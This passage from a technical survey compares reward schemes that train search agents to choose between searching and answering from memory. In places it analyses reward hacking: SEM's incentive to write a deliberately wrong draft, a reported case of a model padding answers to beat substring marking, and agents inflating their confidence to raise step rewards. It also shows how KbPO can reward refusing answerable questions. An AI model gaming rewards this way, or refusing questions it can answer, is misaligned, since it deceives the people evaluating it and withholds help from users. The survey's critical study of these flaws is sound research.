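| AKBE | 46.8 / 2.60 | 55.9 / 1.16 | 45.2 / 2.94 | 54.6 / 1.00 |

With the 4B model, AKBE makes 18% fewer searches than Search-R1. The paper reports an accuracy gain of 1.85 points, a plain average over the seven sets. More than a third of that gain comes from Bamboogle, the smallest set. If every question is weighted equally, the gains are 1.4 points on multi-hop sets and 0.9 on single-hop ones. When added to three other training algorithms, AKBE reduced searches each time but raised multi-hop accuracy by only about half a point or less. A training step took 15% less time on average than with GRPO alone, because attempts without search are quick and the others become shorter.

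On multi-hop questions, OTC-PO loses 4.1 points with the 4B model and 2.5 with the 7B, which supports the objection to reward shaping. It loses almost nothing on single-hop questions. Chen and colleagues did not test SAAS, whose late, conditional penalties are meant to avoid such losses.

On single-hop questions, the 7B version of AKBE averages 1.00 searches per question. It has probably learned to search once on nearly every question, as three of the four IKEA agents did, even though many TriviaQA questions need no search. One possible reason is the prompt under which the model imitates attempts without search. It can learn to skip a search if that prompt allows searching, but it only gets better at recall if the prompt forbids it.

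Much of the saving on multi-hop questions also has little to do with memory, as an experiment with the 4B model shows:

| Examples the model imitates | EM | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 3.16 |
| All kinds | 46.9 | 2.60 |
| Only attempts with search | 46.0 | 2.85 |
| Only attempts without search | 43.6 | 2.15 |

Imitating only the shortest successful searches achieves more than half of AKBE's reduction in searches. Imitating only successful recall cuts searches further but leaves the agent less accurate than with no imitation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the examples with search keep the recall examples from suppressing necessary searches. AKBE therefore shares the danger they see in reward shaping and depends on a balance between the two kinds of example. Increasing the weight on the imitation loss upsets that balance, and accuracy drops sharply when the weight exceeds 0.2.

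They also tried pairing each good attempt with a bad one and training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a loss that raises the probability of the good attempt relative to the bad one. This version outperformed plain GRPO for a while but collapsed after step 150. They attribute the collapse to good and bad attempts both containing searches, so that making the bad ones less likely gradually made searching less likely in general.

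Like SAAS, AKBE does not measure under-search. Its efficiency score is the number of right answers divided by the number of searches, so an agent that guessed on almost everything would score well.

### SEM and DAS: testing the decision within one attempt

Two other methods look for evidence of knowledge inside a single attempt. In SEM, an early design from May 2025, the model has to write a draft answer before it can search. Sha, Cui and Wang (2025), in *SEM*, reward it as follows:

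- If the draft is good enough by F1 and the model stops there, it earns the draft's F1.
- If the draft is wrong and the model searches, it earns the F1 of its second answer.
- Otherwise it earns nothing, so searching after a right draft forfeits the whole reward.

This heavily penalizes searching after a correct draft, but it also creates a loophole. A model that is going to search can protect its reward by writing a deliberately bad draft, because it would lose its entire reward if the draft happened to be right. The paper doesn't report whether this happened.

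Sha and colleagues trained their SEM agent on MuSiQue and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, treating MuSiQue as mostly unknown to the model and MMLU as mostly known. The 7B agent searched on 97.4% of MuSiQue questions and 1.8% of MMLU questions. This is weak evidence that the agent can tell what it knows, since the two sets look very different. On HotpotQA, it searched on 97.5% of questions. The same base model answered 28.3% of HotpotQA from memory in Tang and colleagues' tests, so the SEM agent must have searched on at least nine-tenths of the questions it knew. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, it searched on 14.6% of questions and got 71.8% right, while a baseline that never searched there got 82.6% right.

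DAS corrects agents that have already finished training. For each search the agent made, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *To Search or Not to Search*, go back to that point and make it answer instead. If the forced answer is right, they count the search as over-search and prefer the shorter attempt. When the agent gives a wrong answer, they count it as under-search, make it search again and prefer the longer attempt. They then train on 20,000 examples with DPO. (*AutoSearch*, a related design from 2026, also finds the first step at which an intermediate answer is right, and *AutoSearch* uses it to penalise later searches during reinforcement learning.)

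The gains are small but consistent. On NQ, a 7B Search-R1 agent improved from 38.1% to 39.4% and averaged 1.90 searches instead of 2.01. Its over-search rate fell from 32.8% to 30.8%, and its under-search rate from 52.1% to 51.8%. Training only on over-search examples lowered the over-search rate to 28.8% but raised the under-search rate to 53.6%. Training only on under-search examples lowered the under-search rate to 44.1% but raised the over-search rate to 35.8%.

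Unlike SAAS and AKBE, Zhang and colleagues report both faults, but their under-search rate is a loose measure. It counts a wrong answer even if the agent had already searched several times and another search wouldn't have helped. The under-search examples cut this rate by eight points but raised accuracy by only 0.6, so most of the errors they removed did not become right answers.

The over-search rate has a similar weakness, because a forced answer can be right by luck. On HotpotQA, the rate was 73.8% on questions that ask the agent to compare two things, against 31.9% on questions where one fact leads to the next. Many comparison questions have only two possible answers, so a random guess would often make a necessary search look redundant. Guessing could also cause SAAS to mislabel questions. An agent that picked at random between two answers would get at least two of its four attempts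 right 69% of the time, and SAAS would then label the question NoSearch.

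## KbPO and step-level rewards: using the model's own uncertainty

The rewards described so far depend on whether a model answers correctly without search, so a lucky guess can count as knowledge. An alternative is to use the model's own uncertainty. If five attempts at the Citibank question give five different founding years, the model is probably guessing, even if one of the years is right. Low probabilities on the words of an answer also suggest guessing. Both signs can be checked without a reference answer, but they can miss mistakes that a model makes consistently and confidently.

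KbPO measures how consistent a model's answers are, but its reward still depends on whether they are correct. Sun and colleagues instead use the model's probabilities to score each step of a rollout. Their agent is more accurate than its strongest published rival and concentrates its searches on harder questions. But their reward depends on a given level of confidence meaning the same thing throughout training, which they have not shown for the steps where the agent relies on memory.

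### KbPO's four knowledge states

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Within?*, introduce KbPO (Knowledge boundary Policy Optimization) to teach an agent to judge its search results as well as its memory. Before training, the model answers each training question five times without search. Two measures summarise the answers:

- *Parametric certainty* is the share that match the reference answer.
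- *Semantic stability* is the average similarity between the answers. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stability is the mean cosine similarity over all pairs of embeddings. It is close to 1 if all five answers say the same thing.

KbPO's reward uses only parametric certainty. It treats a question as known if at least three of the five answers are right. KbPO uses stability to choose the training questions, giving priority to known questions with consistent answers and unknown questions with scattered ones.

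This filter should remove some lucky guesses. If a question has two possible answers, a model that picks at random gets at least three of five answers right half the time, but its answers will usually disagree. The filter also tends to drop questions that the model gets wrong in the same way every time. KbPO therefore gives an agent little practice on the questions where it most needs practice, because it is least likely to notice that it needs to search.

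During training, a judge model scores the retrieved passages from 0 to 1, and KbPO counts them as useful from 0.5 upwards. The judge also reads the agent's summary of what it found and decides which sources the agent relied on. The agent earns a reward if its behaviour fits the situation:

| Model knows the answer | Passages are useful | Desired behaviour | Reward | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
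| Yes | Yes | Combine both | +1.0 | Birth country of the CEO behind Starship |
| No | Yes | Rely on the passages | +1.0 | Band behind the 2008 album *Fleet Foxes* |
| Yes | No | Trust memory | +0.2 | Author of *Harry Potter*, when the passages are about an actor |
| No | No | Say "I don't know" | +0.5 | Cinematographer of an obscure Estonian short film |

The agent loses 0.5 for ignoring useful passages and 1.0 for answering when neither source is any good. These values come from the paper's appendix. The main text describes a simpler version with one reward for all matches and one penalty for all mismatches. The agent also earns the F1 score of its answer and small rewards for valid formatting.

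Unlike the earlier designs, KbPO rewards the agent for saying "I don't know." Under exact match or F1 alone, a refusal and a wrong answer both earn nothing, so an agent loses nothing by guessing. Under KbPO, a wrong guess in this state scores 1.5 points less than a refusal. However, the judge's instructions assign a score of 0.5 to passages that are "insufficient" to answer the question, and KbPO counts passages with that score as useful, so on some questions it rewards the agent for relying on passages that don't contain the answer.

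KbPO does little to discourage needless searches. If the agent knows the answer but still searches, and combines useful passages with its memory, it earns +1.0. If it answers the same question without searching, there are no passages to count as useful, so it earns +0.2 at most. KbPO mainly teaches the agent what to do with search results.

A rerun by Cheng and colleagues fits this reading. Their adapted 7B version of KbPO averaged 2.11 searches per NQ question, only slightly fewer than the 2.17 averaged by the untrained model when prompted to search. But its exact match score was much higher, at 49.0% compared with 35.2%.

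### Accuracy and refusals

Feng and colleagues trained on HotpotQA and 2Wiki questions they had made harder by adding facts to look up and replacing precise details with vague ones. Their main measure is the failure rate, which is 100% minus the F1 score minus the share of questions the agent refused to answer. With a 7B model, KbPO's failure rate averaged 58.0% over nine question sets, compared with 69.3% for Search-R1. With a 3B model, the averages were 64.3% for KbPO and 72.2% for Search-R1.

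This measure counts every refusal as a success, even if the agent could have found the answer, so an agent that refused every question would have a failure rate of zero. For the 3B model, the paper splits KbPO's score into F1, which averages 21.6%, and refusals, which average 14.1%. Search-R1's F1 and refusals total 27.8%. If Search-R1 refused fewer than about 6% of the questions, which seems likely because its training did not reward refusals, its F1 was higher than KbPO's.

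Nearly all of the 3B agent's lead over Search-R1 comes from MuSiQue, FRAMES and GAIA (a set of tasks for AI assistants). These are very hard for a 3B model, and KbPO refused between 17.5% and 25.6% of their questions. Its F1 on them was at most 13%, so even random refusals would mostly have fallen on questions it would have got wrong. On NQ and PopQA, which are easier for the model, KbPO had a higher failure rate than Search-R1.

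Feng and colleagues point out that the agent refuses more often on sets where its F1 is lower, and take this as evidence of calibrated uncertainty. The pattern is far from exact, since the agent refused 16.1% of questions on TriviaQA, its best set, but only 2.8% on 2Wiki, where its F1 was 26.7%. It would be more convincing to compare questions within each set, for instance by forcing the agent to answer the ones it had refused and counting how many it got right.

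The ablations give better evidence that the four-state reward helps, because they use F1, which gives no credit for refusals. Removing that reward lowered the 3B agent's average F1 on five sets from 28.1% to 20.8%. Removing the small rewards for valid search calls and answer tags instead lowered it to about 19%. The balance between the states also matters. Without an adjustment to the two rewards for useless passages, the agent's error rate on TriviaQA was 94.9%, compared with 64.0% for the final version.

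One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent remembered an answer or guessed it. The agent had to say which of two films, *Vadakakku Oru Hridayam* or *The $1,000,000 Reward*, had the younger director. Its search returned pages about a medical award. The agent noted that these were irrelevant and named the right film. Feng and colleagues present this as appropriate trust in memory, but the agent mentioned neither director's name nor age, and a guess would have had a 50% chance of being right.

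### KbSD: teaching every token

Feng, Jiang and Wu (2026), three of the KbPO researchers, argue that KbPO's rewards are too sparse, because a penalty marks the agent's behaviour as wrong but doesn't show how it should have reasoned. *KbSD*, their June 2026 paper, adds a teacher to the same four-state scheme. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees hints, including how often the model answered the question correctly without search, how useful the passages are and which of the four behaviours is right. The agent learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token without seeing the hints.

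The loss varies with the knowledge state. When both memory and the passages are good, it trains the agent to focus on the teacher's most likely reasoning. When the agent should refuse, it trains the agent to cover the full range of the teacher's responses, since there are many ways to explain that the evidence is insufficient. In the other two states, the loss combines both aims.

KbSD reduced the average failure rate from 58.0% to 41.2% with the 7B model and from 64.3% to 47.6% with the 3B model. The benefit depends on the loss. On five sets, the 3B agent's failure rate was 61.9% without the teacher and 46.5% with the full method. The agent did almost as well, at 49.1%, when every state used the loss designed for refusals. But when every state used the loss that favours the teacher's most likely reasoning, the failure rate was 64.3%, worse than with no teacher. The paper doesn't separate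 right answers from refusals, so the agent may have improved partly by refusing more often.

KbSD still over-searches. One question mentions a ship of the Royal Australian Navy called HMAS *Platypus*, then asks which organisation the submarine HMAS *AE1* belonged to. The agent searched ten times before answering, although the answer was already in the question. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it to future work to tie the number of searches more closely to knowledge.

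### Rewarding individual steps: β-GRPO and HiPRAG

Like AdaSearch, KbPO labels a whole question as known or unknown, even if the model knows some of the facts needed to answer it. Step-level rewards score each search, and each decision not to search, separately. Wu and colleagues moved toward this in May 2025 with β-GRPO, which uses the model's confidence in its search queries. A rollout gets a reward of 1 if its answer is right and every token in its queries had a probability above 0.4, and 0 otherwise.

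They chose this rule after sampling five responses per question from four Search-R1 models and comparing responses whose queries the model generated with more and less confidence. The more confident group was up to 6 percentage points more accurate, although several comparisons showed no difference. Training with β-GRPO raised a 3B agent's average exact match to 34.4%, compared with 30.9% for the same amount of extra training on correct answers alone. The share of needless searches fell only from 21.1% to 19.9%, but the share of no-search steps with errors fell from 42.0% to 34.7%.

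A model's confidence in a query is a poor guide to whether the search is needed. In the paper's example, the agent was asked which country the football club Sul América is in, and it searched for almost the exact words of the question with a confidence of 0.99. A model can easily copy a question with high confidence whether or not it knows the answer. β-GRPO also doesn't require any level of confidence for answers given without a search, so a lucky guess still earns the full reward.

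HiPRAG, by the same group, directly tests whether each search was needed. The agent writes its reasoning as a series of steps, each ending in a short conclusion. For every search step, the training code gives the query to the current model as a separate question, without search. If a judge model finds that the answer agrees with the step's conclusion, HiPRAG counts the search as redundant. For every step without search, another model checks the reasoning and conclusion, and HiPRAG counts an error as under-search. A correct, well-formatted rollout earns 1 plus 0.4 times its share of good steps, and other rollouts get no bonus.

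The 7B agent reached an average accuracy of 67.2%, compared with 61.2% for the same training without the bonus. Here, and in the results from Sun and colleagues below, an answer counts as right if it contains the reference answer. The agent's over-search rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3%, and its under-search rate from 43.3% to 32.6%. The paper's abstract contrasts the 2.3% with rates of over 27% in earlier work, but those earlier rates come from a different test.

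Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from penalising under-search (wrong answers from memory), at least for a 3B agent trained with PPO. Penalising only under-search raised its accuracy from 59.3% to 63.3%, while penalising only over-search lowered it to 58.8%. Penalising both raised it to 64.1%.

### Scoring steps by reliability

HiPRAG's redundancy test relies on a single answer, which could be a lucky guess. It would also count a search as redundant if the search and the model's memory led to the same mistake. Sun and colleagues therefore ask how reliably the model can reach a conclusion and how much a search improves that reliability.

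They start with the model's uncertainty about a conclusion, which they define as the mean negative log-likelihood of its T tokens:

U = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | everything before it)

If the model gives every token a probability of 90%, U is about 0.1. At 55% it is about 0.6. To learn what these values mean in practice, Sun and colleagues fit a curve before training:

1. They collect 50,000 points at which the model chose to search, each from a different training question.
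2. At each point, the model writes 32 conclusions without seeing the search results.
3. A judge model checks how many of the 32 are right.
4. A smooth curve, f, maps average uncertainty to average accuracy.

The idea builds on *Know More, Know Clearer* (2026), which found that accuracy decays exponentially as uncertainty rises. Each base model gets its own curve, which stays fixed throughout training.

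To score a step during training, the code deletes its conclusion and has the current model write new ones in the same context. It averages their uncertainty and reads the reliability, R, off the curve. The score depends on what the agent did:

- If it did not search, the score is R − b. The reference b is the reliability at the average uncertainty of the 50,000 original search points.
- If it searched, the score is R with the retrieved passages minus R without them.

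The rollout's total reward is 0.8 for a right answer, plus 0.2 for correct formatting, plus 0.2 times the average score of its steps. Unlike HiPRAG's bonus, the step scores count even if the final answer is wrong.

The Citibank question shows how this works, using invented numbers because the paper doesn't list values from its curves. Suppose the model is unsure of the year, with U = 0.60 and a reliability of 0.30. After a search, U falls to 0.10 and reliability rises to 0.80, so the search scores +0.50. The model is fairly sure who was president in a given year, with U = 0.15 and a reliability of 0.75. If b is 0.45, recalling the president scores +0.30. Looking the president up would raise reliability only to 0.80, for a score of +0.05.

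| Rollout | Step scores | Average | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the year, recalls the president | +0.50, +0.30 | 0.400 | right | 1.080 |
| Looks up the year, then the president | +0.50, +0.05 | 0.275 | right | 1.055 |
| Guesses 1815, recalls James Madison | −0.15, +0.30 | 0.075 | right by luck | 1.015 |
| Guesses 1818, recalls James Monroe | −0.15, +0.30 | 0.075 | wrong | 0.215 |

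The lucky guess gets a lower reward than either rollout that checked the year, whereas R1-Searcher++ would give it the largest bonus. The differences are small, but GRPO magnifies them when all the answers are right. In a group with only the first three rollouts, the advantages would be +1.12, +0.19 and −1.31.

For a single step, answering from memory scores higher than searching when the model's reliability is above the midpoint between b and its reliability after a search. In this example, that threshold is 0.625. It falls if the search engine returns poor passages, because searching then helps less.

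### Fewer searches on simple questions, more on hard ones

With a 7B model, Sun and colleagues' agent averaged 69.3% on the seven question sets, against 67.2% for HiPRAG. It scored higher on every set, by 0.1 to 5.6 points. Compared with their own version of HiPRAG, it made 20.9% fewer searches on single-hop questions (1.19 per question instead of 1.51) and 6.6% more on multi-hop questions (2.23 instead of 2.09).

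Sun and colleagues say they implemented the baselines in their own code, but the baseline accuracies they list for each question set are identical to those in the HiPRAG paper. Differences in the training set-up could therefore explain some of the lead in accuracy. With a 3B model, Sun and colleagues' agent scored 61.2% when trained only on answers and formatting, and 65.9% when step scores were added, a gain of 4.7 points. Wu and colleagues' corresponding figures for HiPRAG are 58.5% and 64.4%, a gain of 5.9 points. Each reward clearly beats its own baseline, but these results don't establish which is better.

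The shift in searches from single-hop to multi-hop questions fits an agent that searches when it needs to, but the agent could also have learned it from the form of the questions, without checking its memory. It still averages between 1.09 and 1.21 searches per question on single-hop sets, so it may have learned mainly to avoid second searches. The paper doesn't report how often the agent skipped searching.

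A more direct test groups decisions by how uncertain the model is without search results. The new agent searches less often than HiPRAG when uncertainty is low, and both search frequently when it is high. The new agent's searches also improve its reliability more, especially when it is very unsure. This suggests that the agent responds to its own uncertainty at individual steps, which search counts alone can't establish. The test doesn't show that the agent is unsure whenever it is wrong.

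Both kinds of step score contribute to accuracy, according to ablations with the 3B model:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer and format rewards only | 61.2 |
| Only search steps scored | 62.3 |
| Only no-search steps scored | 63.4 |
| Both scored, using raw confidence | 61.9 |
| Both scored, using the fitted curve | 65.9 |

The raw-confidence version replaces the curve with exp(−U), roughly the average probability of a token. It gains only 0.7 points over using no step scores, so nearly all of the benefit depends on the curve. The curve may help partly because it spreads the scores out more and so gives them more influence. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because halving the weight of the curve-based scores still gave 63.8%.

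Each training step also takes 14.6% longer than with HiPRAG, because the model has to write extra conclusions. Once trained, the agent doesn't need to write them.

### When confidence rises but accuracy does not

Much depends on the curve staying accurate during training, but reinforcement learning can make a model more confident without making it correspondingly more accurate. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training an 8B model with GRPO raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The same change in a search agent would lower U, and the fixed curve would then give a higher reliability estimate.

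In the Citibank example, suppose the model becomes as sure of its guessed years as it is of the president, but its guesses are no better than before. U then falls from 0.60 to 0.15. Guessing the year now scores +0.30 instead of −0.15, and looking it up scores +0.05 instead of +0.50. The rollout with the lucky guess gets a reward of 1.060, and the rollout that looked up the year gets 1.035. The reward would then favour guessing whenever the guesses happened to lead to the right answer.

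The step scores also encourage overconfidence. When every rollout for a question is wrong but correctly formatted, only the step scores differ, and GRPO scales even small differences up to a full-sized training signal. The agent can then improve its reward by sounding surer of conclusions that didn't lead to the right answer. HiPRAG avoids this because it gives no bonus for a wrong answer. The problem is smaller when some rollouts are right and others wrong, because the 0.8 reward for a right answer outweighs any plausible difference in step scores.

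Sun and colleagues partly address this concern by testing whether the reliability estimates were still informative in their final agent, after 400 training updates. They took 10,000 of its search steps and had the model write new conclusions with and without the retrieved passages. A judge model then compared these with reference conclusions. Steps with higher estimated reliability had more accurate conclusions, and searches that raised the estimate more also raised accuracy more.

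But the test shows only that reliability estimates are associated with accuracy, not that they are calibrated. If training had raised every estimate by 0.2 without changing accuracy, higher estimates would still go with higher accuracy. The no-search score would be wrong, though, because it compares the estimate with a fixed reference, and many more estimates would exceed that reference.

The test also leaves out every step where the agent did not search, which is where overconfidence would do the most harm. The curve may fit these steps poorly even before training, because Sun and colleagues fitted it only to points where the model had decided to search. When an agent answers from memory, its reasoning often already contains the answer, so the new conclusions mostly repeat it and have low uncertainty whether or not the answer is correct. A judge could check the no-search steps for errors,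 as in HiPRAG, to show how serious this problem is, but the paper does not report an under-search rate of this kind.

### Search-G1: reading the model's internal state

Cheng and colleagues deal with drift by updating their measurements during training. Their method, Search-G1 (August 2026), uses two small classifiers instead of the probabilities of the model's words. The classifiers take as input the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The first uses the state at the end of the prompt to estimate b, the probability that the model can answer without search. (This b is unrelated to Sun and colleagues' reference.) The second uses the state at the final answer to estimate d, the probability that deleting the retrieved passages would change the answer.

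A right answer without search earns 1 + 0.5b. A right answer with search earns 1 + 0.6 × d × (1 − b), minus 0.02 if the agent searched more than once. A wrong answer earns 0.05 in either case. If b is 0.9, answering correctly from memory earns 1.45 and searching earns at most 1.06. If b is 0.1, answering correctly from memory earns 1.05 and a search that the answer depends on earns up to 1.54, so a lucky guess on a question the model seems not to know gets almost no bonus.

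Training the classifiers still requires knowing the correct answers. Every 25 updates, the current model answers 300 separate questions without search, and Cheng and colleagues refit the first classifier to predict which ones it gets right. They also refit the second classifier, using rollouts where the model searched, with the retrieved passages deleted.

The classifiers need refitting to stay accurate. Cheng and colleagues measure them by AUC, here the probability that the classifier scores a known question higher than an unknown one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. After 150 updates, the refitted knowledge classifier had an AUC of 0.79 with the 3B model and 0.80 with the 7B model, while one that they never refitted had dropped to 0.48 and 0.50.

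This suggests that Sun and colleagues' fixed curve could also become outdated, since it has to last for 400 updates. The evidence is indirect, because hidden states can change in ways that confuse a classifier while the model's probabilities keep much of their meaning. Without refitting the classifier, Search-G1's exact match on 2Wiki fell by only about one point, though its searches increased by about 14%.

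On NQ, the 7B Search-G1 agent had an exact match of 51.2% and averaged 1.86 searches per question, compared with 49.0% and 2.11 for KbPO. Cheng and colleagues' statistical analysis supports a reduction in searches for the 7B model, but doesn't establish that Search-G1 is more accurate than its best rival.

However, the agent doesn't seem to have learned to save those searches for questions it can't answer, even though its reward uses an explicit, regularly updated estimate of what it knows. On 1,000 HotpotQA questions, counting only rollouts with a valid answer, the 7B agent averaged 0.91 searches on questions it could answer from memory and 0.91 on all questions. The 3B agent averaged 1.06 and 1.05. The agent usually still searched when it knew the answer, though rarely more than once. Search-R1 was slightly more selective on the same test, where its 7B model averaged 1.41 searches on known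 questions and 1.50 overall.

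## How each method decides that a model knows the answer

Most of these methods test whether a model knows the answer to a question by having it answer without search and counting the correct answers. They differ in how many answers they sample, when they sample them and how many must be correct. A question that the model answers correctly one time in ten usually counts as known under the most lenient rule but almost never under the strictest.

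| Method | What it samples | When, and from which model | What counts as known | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKEA | N answers without search | Before training, untrained model | At least one right | Yes |
| R1-Searcher++ | 16 attempts with search allowed | Throughout training, current model | No label; favours the right attempts with fewest searches | Yes |
| AdaSearch | Several answers without search | Once, between its two training stages | At least half right | Yes |
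| SAAS | Four attempts without search, four with | Every step, current model | At least two of four right without search | Yes |
| AKBE | Eight attempts without search, 16 with | Every step, current model | At least one of eight right without search | Yes |
| KbPO | Five answers without search | Before training, untrained model | At least three of five right | Yes |
| HiPRAG | One answer to each search query | During training, current model | Answer agrees with the agent's conclusion after searching | No |
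| Step scores from Sun and colleagues | New conclusions for each step | During training, current model | Graded from 0 to 1 by uncertainty | Only to fit the curve |
| Search-G1 | The model's hidden state | During training, current model | Graded from 0 to 1 by a classifier | Only to fit the classifier |

Labels can be wrong for the current model if they come from an earlier or later stage of training. Lin and colleagues suspect that using solve rates from the model before training hurt decision shaping. Offline AKBE takes its labels from a model that has finished training. Chen and colleagues argue that these labels overstate what the weaker model knows at the start, so it learns to skip searches it still needs.

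### Three rules applied to eight answers

Suppose that a model has a fixed probability p of answering a question correctly, and gives eight independent answers. The probability that exactly k of them are right is

P(k) = C(8, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁸⁻ᵏ

where C(8, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of eight. If p is 10%, the chance that none is right is 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the chance that exactly one is right is 8 × 0.1 × 0.9⁷, or 38%. A rule that asks for at least one right answer therefore labels the question "known" 57% of the time, and a rule that asks for two does so 19% of the time.

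| Chance that each answer is right | At least one of eight | At least two of eight | At least four of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 19% | 0.5% |
| 40% | 98% | 89% | 41% |
| 50% (a yes-or-no question answered by coin flip) | 99.6% | 96.5% | 64% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99% |

For the three rules in the table, "known" becomes the more likely label once p passes 8%, 20% and 44%, respectively. AKBE uses the first of these rules. The corresponding value of p is 39% for SAAS, which requires at least two right answers out of four, and 50% for KbPO, which requires at least three out of five.

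IKEA also counts a question as known if at least one sampled answer is right, but Huang and colleagues don't say how many samples they take, and the number makes a large difference. A question that the model answers correctly 10% of the time counts as known 81% of the time with 16 samples and 97% of the time with 32. Taking more samples makes this rule more lenient, whereas it would make an "at least half" rule more accurate.

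How often this happens depends on how many questions have a low p. When a question with a p of 10% passes AKBE's rule, the model has answered it correctly exactly once about two-thirds of the time. Chen and colleagues found that, early in training, the model answered 18.1% of known questions correctly exactly once. Questions with a p of 10% or less therefore made up at most about 27% of those AKBE counted as known. An "at least half" rule would have rejected about a third of AKBE's known questions.

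IKEA's test sets allow a more direct check of the labels. Huang and colleagues had the untrained 3B model answer these questions once, without the worked examples they had used for labelling. On average, it got 48% of the "easy" questions right and 5% of the "hard" ones. The labels clearly separate two groups, but the model has only about an even chance of getting an "easy" question right.

A label based on few samples can still be good. AdaSearch did almost as well with labels from a single answer as with labels from several. Lin and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had already made the model's answers more consistent, so one was usually representative. Random errors in the labels can also average out over many questions. If p is 30%, a single answer produces the label "yes" 30% of the time and "no" 70% of the time. The model still gets more reward for answering "no", which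 is the correct verdict, so the errors only slow learning. "At least one of eight" would label the same questions "yes" 94% of the time, and the model would learn the wrong verdict however long it trained.

### What a wrong label teaches

Wrongly labelling a question "known" generally teaches the model to guess, but how strongly depends on the method. AdaSearch rewards the model for saying that it can answer, and the software then makes it answer from memory. AKBE trains the model to imitate, word for word, the attempt that reached the right answer by luck, including any confident but false recollection behind it. Under KbPO, the mistake matters most when the search also fails, because the reward then favours trusting memory when the agent should have refused to answer. IKEA uses its labels only to choose training questions, so a wrong label only changes the mix of questions.

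When a method wrongly labels a question "unknown", the agent learns to search needlessly, which usually wastes only time and money. KbPO is again an exception, because it can reward the agent for refusing a question it could have answered.

Labels for refusal have the same sampling problem in reverse. *BAPO* (2026) describes a reward for saying "I don't know" and notes that it is hard to make reliable because the limits of an agent's reasoning are difficult to measure. According to Sun and colleagues, this reward applies when none of the sampled attempts is right. With eight attempts, an agent that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all eight 43% of the time. The reward would then encourage it to give up on a question it can sometimes answer.

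### Questions with few possible answers

The coin-flip row in the table describes a model with no relevant knowledge, yet even the strictest of the three rules would label most of the questions it guesses on "known". 2Wiki contains many comparison questions with two possible answers, and results on it suggest that models often guess. In the AdaSearch experiments, the untrained 3B Qwen model, without search or reasoning, answered 19.5% of 2Wiki questions correctly and 8.1% of NQ questions, even though 2Wiki questions were built to need several facts. The 3B Llama model scored 16.2% on 2Wiki and 18.8% on NQ, so the contrast depends on the model, but its 2Wiki score is still high for multi-step questions.

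A stricter threshold helps if the model guesses at random between two options. Requiring seven right answers out of eight would then let through only 3.5% of these questions. But a model may instead follow a fixed pattern, such as always choosing the first option. It will then get all eight answers right on about half of the questions and all eight wrong on the rest. Neither a threshold nor a measure of consistency can detect this. Swapping the order of the options or asking for the underlying facts, such as each director's date of birth, would often reveal it.

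### Marking the answers

A program has to decide whether each sampled answer is right, and different programs disagree. AKBE requires an exact match. SAAS requires an F1 of 1, so the answer must contain the same words as the reference and no others. AdaSearch labels an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. Suppose that the only reference answer to the Citibank question is "James Madison":

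| Model's answer | Exact match | Contains the reference |
|---|---|---|
| James Madison | right | right |
| President James Madison | wrong | right |
| Madison | wrong | wrong |
| James Madison or James Monroe | wrong | right |

Exact matching makes a model seem to know less than it does. AKBE worsens this by scoring any attempt that breaks the required format as −1, so a right answer in the wrong tags counts as a failure. The untrained 7B Qwen model in the AKBE experiments scored 10.7% on TriviaQA even with a search tool. In the SAAS experiments, where GPT-4 marked the answers, a 7B Qwen model got 55.7% right from memory. The models and prompts may differ, but formatting and marking probably explain much of such a large gap. If so, AKBE labels many questions the model can answer as unknown early in training, and some of the apparent growth in knowledge comes from learning the format.

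SAAS also judges answers more strictly when assigning labels than when measuring results. GPT-4 grades the final test answers and would presumably accept "President James Madison", but during training that answer doesn't count towards a NoSearch label.

Checking whether the answer contains the reference answer avoids these errors but introduces others. Song and colleagues found that their model exploited this kind of marking by padding its answers. The risk is smaller in AdaSearch because its first training stage rewards exact matches, which keeps answers short, and because the answers sampled for labels earn no reward. Very short reference answers can also cause false matches. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, and if the reference answer is "no", a literal substring test accepts "I don't know" because "know" contains "no".

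### How the model is asked

Huang and colleagues define internal knowledge as what some probing method can extract from a model, so the boundary of that knowledge depends partly on the method. In the AdaSearch experiments, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before any training, got an average of 11.4% of questions right across seven question sets when it answered directly, and 19.1% when it reasoned first. Tang and colleagues, who had GPT-4 mark the answers, report 23.1% for the same untrained model without search. The share of questions the model appears to know can therefore double depending on how researchers ask the questions and mark the answers.

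Reasoning had the largest effect on Bamboogle, where it raised the Qwen model's score from 5.6% to 24.0%. Bamboogle's questions combine separate facts, which a model may have learned without being able to combine them in a single step. But reasoning lowered the Llama model's score on 2Wiki from 16.2% to 11.3%.

A model can fail a question in all N attempts and still answer it correctly with a different prompt. The 3B model failed every one of IKEA's "hard" questions in all N attempts when the prompt included worked examples. Asked directly, it answered 60 of the 512 hard 2Wiki questions (11.7%) correctly, though some of these were probably lucky choices between two options.

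A label is most useful if it describes how well the finished agent will answer. AdaSearch does this well because it samples answers under the same prompt that the agent receives after it says "yes". Finished agents don't receive IKEA's worked examples or AKBE's no-tool prompt. An AKBE agent may therefore learn to skip a search on a question that it can answer only under the no-tool prompt.

### Outdated reference answers

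The usual training questions and Wikipedia copy are years older than the models. For example, the reference answer to a 2018 question about who is prime minister of the United Kingdom would be Theresa May. A model trained on text from 2024 may correctly name a later prime minister and be marked wrong in every attempt. A search of the 2018 Wikipedia would return Theresa May, so SAAS and AKBE would both classify the question as one that needs a search, and the agent would learn to replace a newer fact with an older one.

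The opposite mistake can also happen when a model remembers only the 2018 answer. The question would be labelled "known", although a user asking today would need a search. Counting right answers can't detect this, and none of the labelling rules in the table checks whether a reference answer is still correct, so it is unclear how many labels are affected. Removing questions about current office-holders, records and other changeable facts before calculating solve rates would partly fix the problem.

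### When the model knows only one step

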